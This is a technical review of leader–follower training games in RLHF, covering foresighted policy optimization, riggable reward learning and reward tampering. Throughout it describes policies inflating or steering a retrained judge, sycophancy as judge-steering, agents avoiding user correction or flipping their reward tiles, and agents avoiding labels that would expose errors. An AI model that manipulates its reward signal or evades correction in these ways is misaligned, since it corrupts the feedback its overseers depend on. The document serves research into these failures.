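Judges rarely retrain completely. Suppose that retraining changes only the judge's intercept and closes a fraction κ of the gap between its average score S(θ) and the true average V(θ). The average score after retraining is then κV(θ) + (1 − κ)S(θ). A policy that correctly anticipates this response pursues a blend of the true goal and the old judge's score, while a policy that plans for complete retraining pursues V alone, even if the judge retrains only partly. In this simple case, predicting an incomplete response more accurately moves the policy further from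 the true goal. Short unrolling has the same weakness because it anticipates only the corrections that the judge makes in a few steps.

Regularizing the intercept c can also reintroduce inflation. If developers add λc² to the loss, the same derivation gives I(θ) = −λc. Inflation is then positive whenever the fitted c is negative, so a foresighted policy gains from outputs that push c down.

Old data has a similar effect. Let a share ρ of the judge's training examples come from the current policy and the rest from earlier outputs. Setting the derivative for c to zero now gives

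I(θ) = ((1 − ρ)/ρ) × (average amount by which the judge underrates the earlier outputs)

In one experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, the judge trained each round on a buffer of 50 outputs, five of them new. This gives ρ = 0.1 and a multiplier of 9, so a converged judge that underrated the older outputs by an average of 0.1 could overrate the new ones by an average of 0.9.

Old data can nevertheless help a myopic policy. In that experiment, outputs were points in a ten-dimensional space, true utility was a narrow peak, and the judge was a network with two hidden layers of 32 units. Myopic training ended far from the peak. Widening both layers to 256 units mostly fixed this. Enlarging the buffer from 1 output to 500 did not help consistently, but keeping every past output let myopic training approach the peak. The myopic gradient depends on the judge's slope near the policy, and that slope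 is more likely to be right if the judge was trained on a wide range of outputs. Keeping old data therefore helps myopic training but undermines the averaging result that foresight relies on.

Pairwise losses depend only on the difference between two answers' scores, so the intercept c cancels and the comparisons don't determine the average score. The policy's average margin over a reference model's answers is an imperfect substitute, because the loss constrains margins only through the predicted probability of winning. Raising a margin from 5 to 10 changes that probability from 99.3% to 99.995%, so the judge can greatly overrate an answer that already wins reliably, with almost no effect on its loss.

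Finally, labellers make mistakes. If each label is the true value plus an error e, the intercept makes the judge's average score match the average label, and I(θ) equals the average of e. Foresight then cancels the errors the judge makes in learning from the labels, but the policy still gains from outputs that fool the labellers.

### Two prompts and a judge with one weight

The following example is a new illustration, not a published result. Prompts A and B are equally common. The policy answers A with a number a and B with a number b, both between 0 and 1. The true value of its answer is a on prompt A and −0.1b on prompt B, so the best policy has a = 1 and b = 0, with an average value of 0.5. The judge cannot tell the prompts apart. It scores every output as w times the output, and its developers fit w by least squares to the true values of the current outputs, which gives

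w* = (a² − 0.1b²)/(a² + b²)

If a starts above b, w is positive and a myopic policy raises both outputs until a = b = 1. The judge's average score and the true average value are then both 0.45. A foresighted policy maximizes w*(a + b)/2 by choosing a = 1 and b ≈ 0.37. The table also shows a judge with an intercept, which scores each output as w times the output plus c, and a variant in which the true value on prompt B is +0.1b. The value of a is 1 in every row.

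| True value on B | Judge | Policy | b | Score | True value | Inflation | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1b | No intercept | Myopic | 1 | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.050 |
| −0.1b | No intercept | Foresighted | 0.37 | 0.594 | 0.481 | 0.113 | 0.019 |
| −0.1b | Intercept | Myopic | 1 | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.050 |
| −0.1b | Intercept | Foresighted | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| +0.1b | No intercept | Myopic | 1 | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0 | 0 |
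| +0.1b | No intercept | Foresighted | 0.47 | 0.615 | 0.524 | 0.092 | 0.026 |

Against the judge without an intercept, foresight cut the true loss from 0.050 to 0.019 but raised inflation from 0 to 0.113. The policy's score on prompt B grows in proportion to b, while that answer's pull on the judge's weight w grows only with b², so a small b inflates the score with little effect on w. At the best policy, where b = 0, the reaction term for b is zero, so a foresighted policy moves away from that point just as a myopic one would, and the game has no equilibrium there.

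If the judge's line has an intercept, it passes through both true values whenever a and b differ, and the foresighted policy reaches an honest equilibrium. At a = 1 and b = 0, the myopic gradient for b is +0.5 and the reaction term is −0.55, which sum to the true slope of −0.05. Even with the intercept, the myopic policy ends at a = b = 1.

The last two rows show that foresight can also make things worse. When the answer to prompt B is worth slightly more than nothing, the myopic policy reaches the best outcome, a = b = 1, with no inflation. The foresighted policy lowers b to 0.47, which raises w from 0.55 to 0.84 and so increases its score on prompt A. It ends up with a higher score but a lower true value than the myopic policy.

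The benefit of the intercept is lost when labellers are fooled. Suppose the answer to prompt B is worth −0.1b but labellers rate it +0.1b. The foresighted policy then chooses b = 1 and scores 0.55, but its true value is 0.45.

These problems arise only with at least two outputs. With one output, a line through the origin can always match its true value (unless the output is zero), so anticipating the judge amounts to pursuing the true goal even without an intercept. This is why the reaction term recovered the true slope in the earlier one-choice examples. The controlled environments of Gauthier and colleagues are close to this case because they have a single prompt and a policy with little or no randomness.

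### A discriminator that cannot see the difference

A GAN's discriminator trains on correct labels because the training code knows which images are real. But even a discriminator trained to its best response could be too limited to notice that the generator had missed most of the data. In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) proved that a discriminator with p parameters cannot reliably distinguish a distribution from a large enough sample of it. With a sample of about p/ε² images, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, with high probability no such discriminator can separate the two by more than ε.

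A generator could memorize a large enough set of real images and output one of them at random, and a discriminator of limited size would measure a distance of almost zero between its output and the real data. For continuous data, an unlimited discriminator would measure the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which would be log 2, its largest possible value. Showing the limited discriminator more real images does not help, because the limit comes from its size.

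The bound covers every discriminator in the class, including the best response, so in a zero-sum game even a generator that perfectly anticipated that response would gain at most about ε by becoming more diverse. The quadratic discriminator discussed earlier, which could not distinguish a coin flip between +1 and −1 from a normal distribution, is a small example of the same problem.

Arora and colleagues also proved that such a point can be an approximate equilibrium for any data distribution, assuming the generator can produce nearly any single image. When a mixture of roughly p/ε² generators, again ignoring logarithmic factors, is paired with a discriminator that always outputs one half, neither player can gain much by changing strategy. A single network with one extra layer and on the order of p² parameters can imitate the mixture. They did not show that training finds these points, but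 they report that a follow-up study confirmed the lack of diversity in practice.

How serious this is depends on the size of the discriminator and the number of modes in the data. For a discriminator with a million parameters and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 100 million images, and a generator that produced that many would look diverse by everyday standards. That many images guarantees the discriminator is fooled, but fewer may be enough. The number of modes in high-dimensional data can also grow exponentially with the dimension, in which case 100 million images would still miss nearly all of them.

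Arora and colleagues also show that the distance a limited discriminator measures on a moderate number of training images carries over to the full distributions. They suggest that if human vision is also a network of moderate size, a small distance could be enough for images to look realistic to people, even when the generator has not learned the distribution. Such a generator would meet the true goal if that goal was convincing images, but not if it was the full variety of the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly notes that a small measured distance can mean either that the distributions match or that the discriminator class is too weak to detect the difference.

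### When several judges fit equally well

The reaction term also assumes that the judge has one definite response. Gauthier and colleagues tested this in their ten-dimensional environment by computing the Hessian of the judge's loss at 81 checkpoints. Its smallest eigenvalue was negative every time and fell as low as −10.2, so the judge was never at a minimum, let alone a unique one. In a direction of negative curvature, the inverse Hessian reverses the predicted response. Even so, the correction computed with the inverse Hessian pointed nearly the same way as the version that uses the identity matrix instead, which takes less compute (mean cosine similarity 0.956). This suggests that the directions of negative curvature had little effect on the correction in this run, but it does not show whether either version predicted the judge's actual response.

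Large networks usually have many parameter settings that fit the data about equally well. Researchers in bilevel optimization, where one optimization problem is nested inside another, regard the leader's problem as ill-posed when the follower has several equally good solutions. *A Sensitivity-Based Method for Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2025) gives a small example. The leader picks x to minimize x² + y², and the follower picks y between 0 and 1 to minimize −xy. The follower chooses 1 when x is positive and 0 when x is negative. At x = 0, every y is equally good for the follower, but the leader's objective can be anything from 0 to 1 depending on y.

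An optimistic leader assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor, and a pessimistic leader assumes that the follower breaks them against it. Garrido-Merchán calls the resulting solutions strong and weak Stackelberg equilibria. According to *Bilevel Programming Problems* (2025), game theorists more often use the pessimistic version, while optimization researchers have favored the optimistic one because it is easier to handle. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025) explains that pessimism effectively adds a third level, since the solver must also find which of the follower's best responses is worst for the leader, for each choice the leader makes. *A true single-level reformulation for pessimistic bilevel optimization* (2026) notes that the pessimistic problem has also received less attention.

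How a tie is broken sometimes hardly matters. In Garrido-Merchán's two-by-two game, a cautious leader can break the tie by playing Up 49% of the time instead of exactly half, which lowers its payoff only from 3.5 to 3.49.

Ties among the judge's best responses are also harmless in the favorable case above. Every best response of a squared-loss judge with an unpenalized intercept gives the same average score, so the leader's objective is the same whichever one training finds. Ties can still mislead a myopic policy. If a = b = 1 in the two-prompt example, any w and c that add up to 0.45 fit equally well. A judge with w = −1 and c = 1.45 would push both outputs down to zero, where the true value is zero.

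With pairwise losses, some judges always tie for the lowest loss, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the loss. An optimistic leader could assume an arbitrarily large constant, so its objective would have no upper limit. Fixing the reference model's average score at zero removes this tie.

Outputs that nobody labels create a more damaging tie. Suppose the judge in the two-prompt example has a separate weight for each prompt, each between −1 and 1, and labellers see only the answers to prompt A. Their labels then leave the weight for prompt B undetermined. An optimistic policy assumes a weight of 1 and chooses b = 1, expecting a score of 1 when its true value is 0.45. A pessimistic policy assumes a weight of −1 and chooses b = 0, which here is the honest optimum. If the answer to prompt B were really worth +0.1b, pessimism would lower the policy's true value by 0.05 but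 still produce no inflation. Deliberately pessimistic critics in reinforcement learning from fixed datasets involve a similar trade-off.

Real training follows neither convention. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues, 2022) showed that the response it reaches depends on the optimizer and the starting point. Cold starts, which retrain the inner model from scratch after each outer update, and warm starts, which continue from its previous parameters, can settle on different solutions. Warm-started inner models can also encode a surprising amount of information about the outer objective, even when the outer problem has only a few parameters. In the policy-judge setting, the judge is the inner model, so a reward model that developers keep updating might retain traces of what earlier policies were optimizing. Its response would then depend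 on training history as well as the current policy, and a reaction term computed from the current policy alone would leave out the effect of that history.

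## Reward models retrained on the policy's own outputs

When developers keep retraining a reward model on the policy's latest answers, the policy influences what the reward model learns. Gauthier and colleagues studied this loop in iterated RLHF, worked out what a myopic policy ignores, proposed a correction, and tested it on two toy problems and a small language model.

### Alignment collapse

Gauthier and colleagues use the term "alignment collapse" for the failure of myopic training to reach the Stackelberg equilibrium, as the policy exploits the judge's errors round after round. Other researchers have used the term for a different problem, in which ordinary fine-tuning makes a model less safe.

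The paper gives two explanations for the failure that don't quite agree. The main one is that retraining on exploitative answers reinforces the errors behind those answers. The explanation in an appendix is that retraining corrects the scores of overrated answers, but by then the policy has moved on to others that the judge has not seen. The second explanation fits the mathematics better, because with accurate labels, a small training step on an overrated answer lowers that answer's score. Retraining can therefore strengthen errors only on other answers.

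Their linear experiment shows that training can also go wrong without the policy and judge chasing each other. Each output is a list of 50 numbers, and its true utility peaks at 10 when the first three numbers equal 2 and the rest equal 0. The judge scores an output by a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights that start near 1 for the first three and near 0 for the other 47, with small random errors. In each of 300 rounds, the policy takes one gradient step, and the judge then takes one step toward the true utility of the resulting output. Under myopic training, the 47 unwanted numbers grew and true utility fell.

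Training gives the judge no information that the 47 small weights should be zero. Each training step adds a multiple of the latest output to the judge's weights, while the policy moves its output toward those weights. In the idealized version described earlier, the policy's output therefore stays on the line set by the judge's initial weights. With the experiment's settings and typical starting weights, the policy settles on an output worth about 3.9, while the best output on that line is worth about 6.

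### The effective reward

A foresighted policy can use ordinary reinforcement learning if its reward changes. Gauthier and colleagues show that following the leader's full gradient is equivalent to an ordinary policy update, with the usual KL penalty, on this effective reward:

r̃(x, y) = r(x, y) + ḡᵀI(x, y)

Here I(x, y) is the answer's influence on the judge's trained parameters, and ḡ is the gradient of the policy's average score with respect to φ. Their product estimates how much that average score would change if this answer counted slightly more in the judge's training.

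For a judge trained by squared error on true values U, the added term is

ḡᵀI(x, y) = −(r(x, y) − U(x, y)) · ḡᵀH⁻¹∇φr(x, y)

where H is the Hessian of the judge's loss. The first factor is the amount by which the judge overrates the answer. The second measures how far the policy's average score rises when training raises the score of this one answer. If the second factor is positive, overrated answers lose reward and underrated ones gain it, which is the basis for the claim that a foresighted policy corrects itself.

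With pairwise comparisons, the first factor becomes the judge's overconfidence, which is the probability the judge assigns to the answer beating a reference answer minus the probability that people prefer the answer to the reference.

### Three forms of foresighted policy optimization

Foresighted policy optimization (FPO) adds the correction, scaled by a coefficient γ, to the policy's objective. With γ = 1, the exact form gives the leader's full gradient, but it requires the inverse Hessian.

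The relaxed and lookahead forms are the estimates described earlier that need less compute. The relaxed correction is proportional to how much an answer's score changes when the current judge takes one training step on that answer. The lookahead form estimates this change from the judge's last two checkpoints, φₜ₋₁ and φₜ.

| Form | Correction for a single scored answer | Uses the true value when scoring answers |
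|---|---|---|
| Exact | ḡᵀI(x, y) | Yes |
| Relaxed | −(r − U)‖∇φr‖² | Yes |
| Lookahead | r(x, y) under φₜ minus r(x, y) under φₜ₋₁ | No |

In the relaxed form, let k = γ‖∇φr‖². The judge's score plus the correction is then

r − k(r − U) = (1 − k)r + kU

so the policy optimizes a mixture of the judge's score and the true value. At k = 1 the judge drops out altogether. Better behavior under the relaxed form is therefore weak evidence for foresight, because any method that shows the policy the true value should improve it.

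The lookahead form avoids this problem, but every resting point of myopic training is also a resting point of lookahead training. When training is at rest, the judge's last two checkpoints are identical, so the correction is zero for every answer and the policy's gradient is the myopic one. In the earlier example with the reward θ − θ²/2, a lookahead actor at θ = 2 would stay there, although the reward peaks at θ = 1. The correction may change the path training takes, or whether it settles at all, but it cannot remove a bad myopic equilibrium like the one Gauthier and colleagues prove exists for a linear judge.

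### Steering that the relaxed form leaves out

The exact and relaxed forms can differ in whether they give an answer a penalty or a bonus. Suppose a judge has a single weight w, currently 1, and scores an answer as w times one feature of the answer. Nearly all the policy's answers have a feature value of 2 and a true value of 2, so the judge scores them correctly. The policy could also give an answer with a feature value of −1 and a true value of −10. The judge scores it −1, which is 9 too high.

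If the policy gives this terrible answer, retraining will lower the answer's score. The answer's feature is negative, so retraining does this by raising w, which also raises the scores of all the ordinary answers. The exact correction for the terrible answer is +4.5, so its effective reward is 3.5, compared with 2 for an ordinary answer. A foresighted policy would therefore start giving the terrible answer some of the time, and an even worse answer would get a larger positive correction. The relaxed correction at γ = 1 is −9, which makes the reward −10, the answer's true value.

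The relaxed form avoids this incentive because it includes only an answer's effect on its own score. It leaves out the answer's effect on other answers' scores, which is part of what makes the exact form a leader's gradient. An unpenalized intercept in the judge would also remove the incentive here.

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that steering explains sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell people what they want to hear, because it is an optimal strategy for a policy that can influence its judge. This fits poorly with their main argument, because the myopic updates in the standard training they criticize give no credit for influencing the judge. The explanation applies better to a policy with foresight.

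They also propose using the reaction term as a warning sign. The term is generally nonzero where myopic training has settled, so developers might monitor it to detect collapse without knowing the true values. But it would raise false alarms, because it is also nonzero in the variant of the two-prompt example where the myopic policy reaches the best outcome.

### Toy problems with known true values

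In the linear experiment, the relaxed correction with γ = 0.1 kept the policy close to the peak of true utility. For a linear judge, ∇φr is the output itself, so k is 0.1 times the output's squared length, or 1.2 at the peak. Near the peak, the policy was optimizing 1.2 times the true utility minus 0.2 times the judge's score, minus a small penalty for large outputs. Unlike the myopic policy, it also had direct access to the slope of true utility, because Gauthier and colleagues estimated the policy's gradient by evaluating the whole objective, including true utility, at slightly shifted outputs.

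The second toy problem is the ten-dimensional one described earlier, with a small neural network as the judge. Each of its 4,000 rounds has 15 policy steps followed by a judge update. The myopic policy first moved toward the best output and then drifted away from it, while the policy with the relaxed correction came close to the best output. The results were consistent over five random seeds.

Myopic training also did much better with a wider judge or a full history of past outputs. Gauthier and colleagues tested these changes only with myopic training, so it is unclear whether FPO adds anything once the judge is wide enough or keeps its full history. A developer would probably try both changes before FPO, since neither requires true values when scoring the policy's answers.

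The judge's loss violated the theory's convexity assumption throughout this experiment, yet the corrections computed with the inverse Hessian and with the identity matrix pointed in nearly the same direction. They would tend to agree in this environment anyway, because the policy's outputs are nearly identical, with a standard deviation that falls from 0.1 to 0.001. If the judge's error on these outputs is small, the gradient of the correction is the slope of that error multiplied by a single number, and the Hessian affects only that number. A language model answers many different prompts, and there the Hessian also determines how training on one answer changes the scores of others, so the toy result is weak evidence about language models.

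### The language-model experiment

Gauthier and colleagues then tried FPO on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion parameters. The judge was an existing reward model built on DeBERTa, a smaller text-processing network, and they trained only its last layer. A frozen copy of the Llama model took the place of human labelers. Training ran for 500 rounds, each with these steps:

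1. The policy writes eight answers of up to 32 tokens to one prompt, and the frozen model writes a reference answer.
2. Standard training selects the answer with the highest judge score. FPO selects the answer with the highest sum of judge score and correction, using γ = 10 for the relaxed form and γ = 350 for the lookahead form.
3. The judge trains on the frozen model's preference between the selected answer and the reference.
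4. The policy trains to make the selected answer more likely.

After training, each model answered the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the answers in pairs without being shown which model wrote each one.

| Comparison | Wins for the first | Wins for the second | Ties | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹² |
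| Lookahead FPO against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 0.029 |
| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 8.0 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, were about 49% for all three models, so neither form of FPO noticeably reduced general ability.

The relaxed form used more information than standard training, so its lead is hard to attribute to foresight. To compute its correction, it used the frozen model's preferences for all eight candidates in every round, 4,000 in total. Standard training used 500, one per round, and only to train the judge. A fair control would train the standard judge on all eight preferences or select answers by the frozen model's preference alone, but Gauthier and colleagues report neither.

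The lookahead form is a fairer test, since it used the same 500 preferences as standard training, but its result is much weaker. Nearly half of its comparisons were ties, and it won 54.6% of the rest. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.057. On the 59 questions classed as adversarial, it won 21 and lost 17.

These p-values also measure only how the results vary across questions. Each method was trained only once, so a run with a different random seed could give a different gap or reverse the lookahead result. The pipeline took about ten hours on a laptop, so repeated runs would be practical.

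Gauthier and colleagues also checked how well the lookahead form detects overconfidence. Its estimate had the correct sign for about 93% of candidates, and for 99.6% of those with above-median errors. The correction changed which answer the training code selected in 224 of the 500 rounds. But accurate signs don't necessarily help with selection. If the judge is overconfident about all eight answers to a prompt, the sign gives no reason to choose one over another. The relaxed form's large lead over the lookahead form suggests that the finer detail in the frozen model's preferences mattered more than the sign.

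### What the frozen model preferred

Gauthier and colleagues defined an answer's true utility as 5 minus its average cross-entropy per token under the frozen model, within fixed limits. An answer has high utility if the frozen model assigns its wording high probability, whether or not the answer is correct. The policy's training also starts from the frozen model, so the relaxed correction favors text that the original model would have been likely to write.

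The TruthfulQA win rates do not show whether either form of FPO reduced score inflation or true loss. Both quantities depend on the frozen model's utility, which the published comparisons do not measure for the trained policies. Part of the relaxed form's advantage could come from keeping the policy close to the original model. The results include no comparison with the untrained model, which would test this.

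The sample answers suggest another possible explanation. The relaxed model refused to say which vaccines permanently modify DNA, although no common vaccine does. It also claimed to have no information about the Gulf state whose name begins with "United". Qwen's instructions were to penalize confident false statements, so declining to answer may have scored higher than answering wrongly. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happened.

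Training only the judge's last layer also limits the test. It makes the loss convex, so the theory's assumptions are more plausible than in the toy network, but only because the experiment avoids the harder problem of retraining a full reward model. The layer has fewer than a thousand weights, so inverting its Hessian would have been practical. Gauthier and colleagues did not compare the exact and relaxed forms, which would have shown how much steering across answers mattered.

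The relaxed correction can also reverse its sign in this setting. If only the judge's last layer is trainable, ∇φr is the feature vector h(y) that the frozen layers compute for the answer y. The pairwise correction is then minus the overconfidence times h(y)ᵀ(h(y) − h(y′)), where y′ is the reference answer. If h(y′) points in the same direction as h(y) but is longer, the inner product is negative, and the correction rewards an answer the judge is overconfident about.

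The judge did not behave much like a follower. The theory assumes that the judge trains close to convergence between policy updates, but the policy and the judge both accumulated gradients over four rounds before each update, so each received 125 updates in total.

### Other leader-follower games for language models

Cai and colleagues sort game-based alignment methods by whether the players act within the same round or in a fixed order. Several fixed-order methods are called Stackelberg, but their followers are quite different.

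STA-RLHF, proposed by Makar-Limanov, Prakash and colleagues in a 2024 workshop paper, is the method closest to FPO. The language model leads and the reward model follows. Gauthier and colleagues describe its algorithm as a heuristic with nested gradient updates that does not derive the effective reward. If the inner updates only train the reward model further before each policy step, the policy trains against a better judge, but its update still omits the reaction term. BLPO, which shares four of STA-RLHF's five authors, does estimate that term for actor-critic training.

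*Stackelberg Game Preference Optimization for Data-Efficient Alignment of Language Models* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the judge with an adversary. Its method, SGPO, builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. An answer scores higher the more likely the policy makes it relative to a reference model. The follower is the distribution of preference data that is worst for the current policy, among those within a Wasserstein distance ε of the observed preferences. This distance is the least average movement needed to turn one distribution into the other.

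Chu and colleagues prove that, for any preference distribution within this distance, the policy's shortfall from the best policy for that distribution is at most a constant times ε. They also claim that SGPO's advantage over DPO grows with the size δ of the shift in preferences. For that comparison they assume δ > 2ε, so the shifted preferences lie outside the region the guarantee covers.

The practical version starts with 2,000 human-labeled pairs, about one-thirtieth of the dataset. The policy then writes new answers and ranks them itself, and the follower reweights the resulting pairs before the next policy update. After three rounds, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a win rate of 40.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers, and Mistral-7B reached 35.8%. After correcting for answer length, the win rates were 33.3% and 24.4%. The worst-case follower guards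 against small labeling errors, but a policy that ranks its own answers might make consistent errors larger than ε.

In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025), both players are policies. The leader answers a prompt, and the follower sees both the prompt and the answer and writes a response that people should prefer to the leader's. The leader learns to give answers that are hard to improve on. Unlike the leader in the earlier two-by-two game, it gains nothing by randomizing, because the follower sees its answer before responding.

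The method is meant for preferences that form a cycle. Suppose 40% of people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. A majority then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The leader chooses A because its lowest win rate against a rival, 40% against C, is higher than the lowest for B or C. When asked to improve on an answer, the follower replies to A with C, to C with B, and to B with A.

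An ordinary reward model cannot represent this cycle, so its ranking depends on which pairs people compare. Pásztor and colleagues point out that if the data contain only comparisons of A with B and B with C, the reward model ranks A first. By the same reasoning, B would rank first if only the comparison of A with B were missing, and C would rank first if only the comparison of B with C were missing. In iterated RLHF, the policy's answers help determine which pairs people see, so a policy could influence the ranking even if every label were correct.

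In experiments with models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the follower, which could see the leader's answer, consistently beat policies from ordinary RLHF and from Nash-based training. The leader did about as well as the Nash-based policy, so anticipating the follower's response gave it little measurable advantage. The follower also improved answers from models it had not trained with.

| Method | Leader | Follower | How the leader accounts for the response |
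|---|---|---|---|
| FPO | Language model | Reward model retrained on its answers | Correction to each answer's reward |
| STA-RLHF | Language model | Reward model | Nested gradient updates |
| SGPO | Language model | Worst-case shift in preference data | Trains on the shifted data |
| Stackelberg learning from human feedback | Language model | Second language model that revises the answer | Trains against the revisions |

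The last two games are zero-sum, so the reaction term vanishes when the follower is at its best response. The leader cannot gain by making the follower more lenient, because the follower's objective is to lower the leader's payoff. However, neither follower is a judge that learns from the policy's outputs. The payoffs come from preference labels or a preference model outside the game, whose errors the policy can still exploit.

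## Why foresight can reward influencing the judge

The reaction term credits a policy for any change in the judge that raises the policy's score, so foresight can reward the policy for making the judge more lenient. Myopic updates don't create this incentive. The better a method predicts the judge's training, the easier the incentive is to exploit.

### Reward functions that the learner can choose

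*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns its reward function while acting to maximize it. The paper defines a learning process as a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions, given everything the agent has done and observed. Whichever reward function the agent ends up with determines its score.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if the environment alone determines which reward function is correct, so the agent's actions can only reveal it. A process is riggable if the reward function it learns on average depends on the agent's behavior.

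Their main example is a child deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and treats the answer as final. Banking is easier to succeed at, so a child who learns to value banking gets a reward of 10, and one who learns to value medicine gets 1. If the parents always agree, asking either of them only uncovers a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. But if the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child can pick a reward function by choosing which parent to ask, so the process is riggable.

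If asking the mother carries a penalty of 1, whichever career turns out to be right, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available from asking the father. But asking her is the worse choice under both reward functions. Someone who values banking would get 10 by asking the father and 9 by asking the mother, and someone who values medicine would get 1 by asking the father and 0 by asking the mother. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when replacing the reward functions it can learn with some others would produce this kind of guaranteed loss.

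The same loss occurs in the earlier two-prompt example. In the variant where the answer to prompt B is worth +0.1b, every judge that retraining can produce has a positive weight w, and so scores a = b = 1 above a = 1 and b = 0.47. The foresighted policy still chooses b = 0.47 because that raises w.

Armstrong and colleagues also define a weaker condition, unriggability, which requires only that the agent's behavior leave the average learned reward function unchanged. An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. Suppose a fair coin decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded if its side loses. The reward function still favors white or black with equal probability, so the process is unriggable, but the agent gains by reversing because losing on purpose is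 much easier than winning.

To see how learning algorithms respond to such incentives, the researchers built the career example as a small grid. The banker reward function gives 10 for reaching the money, the doctor reward function gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope, and each move subtracts 0.1. The father is closer to the starting square than the mother, whose answer the researchers treated as correct. An agent that has asked neither parent values each career at half its usual reward. The researchers trained a standard Q-learning agent 1,000 times per setting and compared it with a "counterfactual" agent, which pursues the reward function it would have learned by following a fixed route to the mother.

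| Parents' answers | What the standard agent learns to do | Its own estimate | Its true value | Counterfactual agent's true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

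In the middle row, the standard agent avoids learning because either parent's answer would lower its score. A language model trained with foresight has a similar incentive to avoid giving answers if labeling them would correct the judge's errors about its other answers.

For a reward model, the counterfactual remedy would mean scoring the policy with the judge that would have resulted from training on a fixed policy's outputs. The policy could not influence this judge, but the judge would learn nothing about the new kinds of output the policy produces, and learning about them is the reason for retraining. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, writing that a process people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable".

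### Agents that expect their reward function to change

How an agent treats future changes to its reward function depends on which version it uses to evaluate the future. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) compares several agent designs in a grid that contains rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds in a goal area, but the reward function initially rewards rocks. The agent can correct this by visiting a simulated user. It can also step on two tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and for diamonds between −1 and +1.

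| How the agent plans | Best behavior under that design |
|---|---|
| Counts whatever reward the future reward function will give | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Judges the future by its present reward function, but expects later actions to follow the later one | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Judges the future by its present reward function and ignores any change to it | Leaves the tiles alone, does not avoid the user, and collects diamonds |
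| Treats the user's feedback as evidence about a fixed intended reward | Goes to the user first, then collects diamonds |

These behaviors are predictions from an analysis of each design's incentives, not results from training runs. The analysis assumes, among other things, that the reward function's settings don't directly affect the rest of the environment. If they did, an agent might change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate.

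The leader's gradient is closest to the design in the top row, because it scores the policy with the later judge. A myopic update corresponds to the third row, which ignores the change. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, ignoring the change is safe because the user's correction arrives anyway. Ignoring the change helps a myopic policy less when its judge never makes the needed correction, as with the actor that settled at θ = 2 when the reward peaked at θ = 1.

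The second design poses a different risk. Neither the reaction term nor a myopic update trains a policy to protect its present judge. A policy would do so only if it already pursued some goal of its own and knew that later training would change that goal. Everitt and colleagues report that the learning algorithm can matter as well as the objective, since earlier analyses suggest that Q-learning may naturally ignore future changes, while some versions of SARSA, a related algorithm, may take them into account.

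### Incentives that an outer loop uncovers

Training as a whole can take the future into account even when each update ignores it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners that change the data they will face later, as when a news recommender alters its readers' interests. They call an incentive present if a behavior would improve performance, and revealed if the learner would tend to acquire that behavior given enough capacity and experience. With a myopic learner, the incentive to change future data is still present but hidden.

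Their reinforcement-learning test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action. Defecting raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next one by 1, so an agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step and one that always defects earns −0.5. The designers set the discount factor γ to 0 because they intended the agent to consider only its current reward. The agent passes the test if it defects, because cooperating would show that the effect on later rewards had influenced training.

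Ordinary policy-gradient learners almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many agents in parallel, periodically replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth, and randomly adjusts their settings. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Each agent's own updates were still myopic, but the outer loop selected agents by scores that included the effects of their earlier actions. The same pattern appeared in a supervised-learning test, where predicting one number poorly made another easier to predict at the next step.

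The outer loop could uncover the incentive even when it ran after every step, which is too soon to reward an agent for an action's later effects. Krueger and colleagues suspect that correlation was responsible, because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so its current reward tends to be high. Q-learning with γ = 0 and no outer loop can also wrongly credit the current action for that reward. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time.

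They also simulated a news recommender whose choices changed both what readers liked and which readers stayed. Population-based training, with 20 recommenders and a selection step every ten time steps, improved accuracy faster but also shifted readers' interests faster and further. Compared with ordinary training at the same accuracy, it caused more shift when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below. They built the shift into the simulation, so the result concerns only how much population-based training increased it.

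Their remedy, context swapping, rotates learners through separate copies of the environment, so that a learner rarely benefits from the changes it caused. Context swapping brought failures in the two simple tests close to the ordinary level, although agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time when ten learners went through selection at every step. It did not work well in the news simulation.

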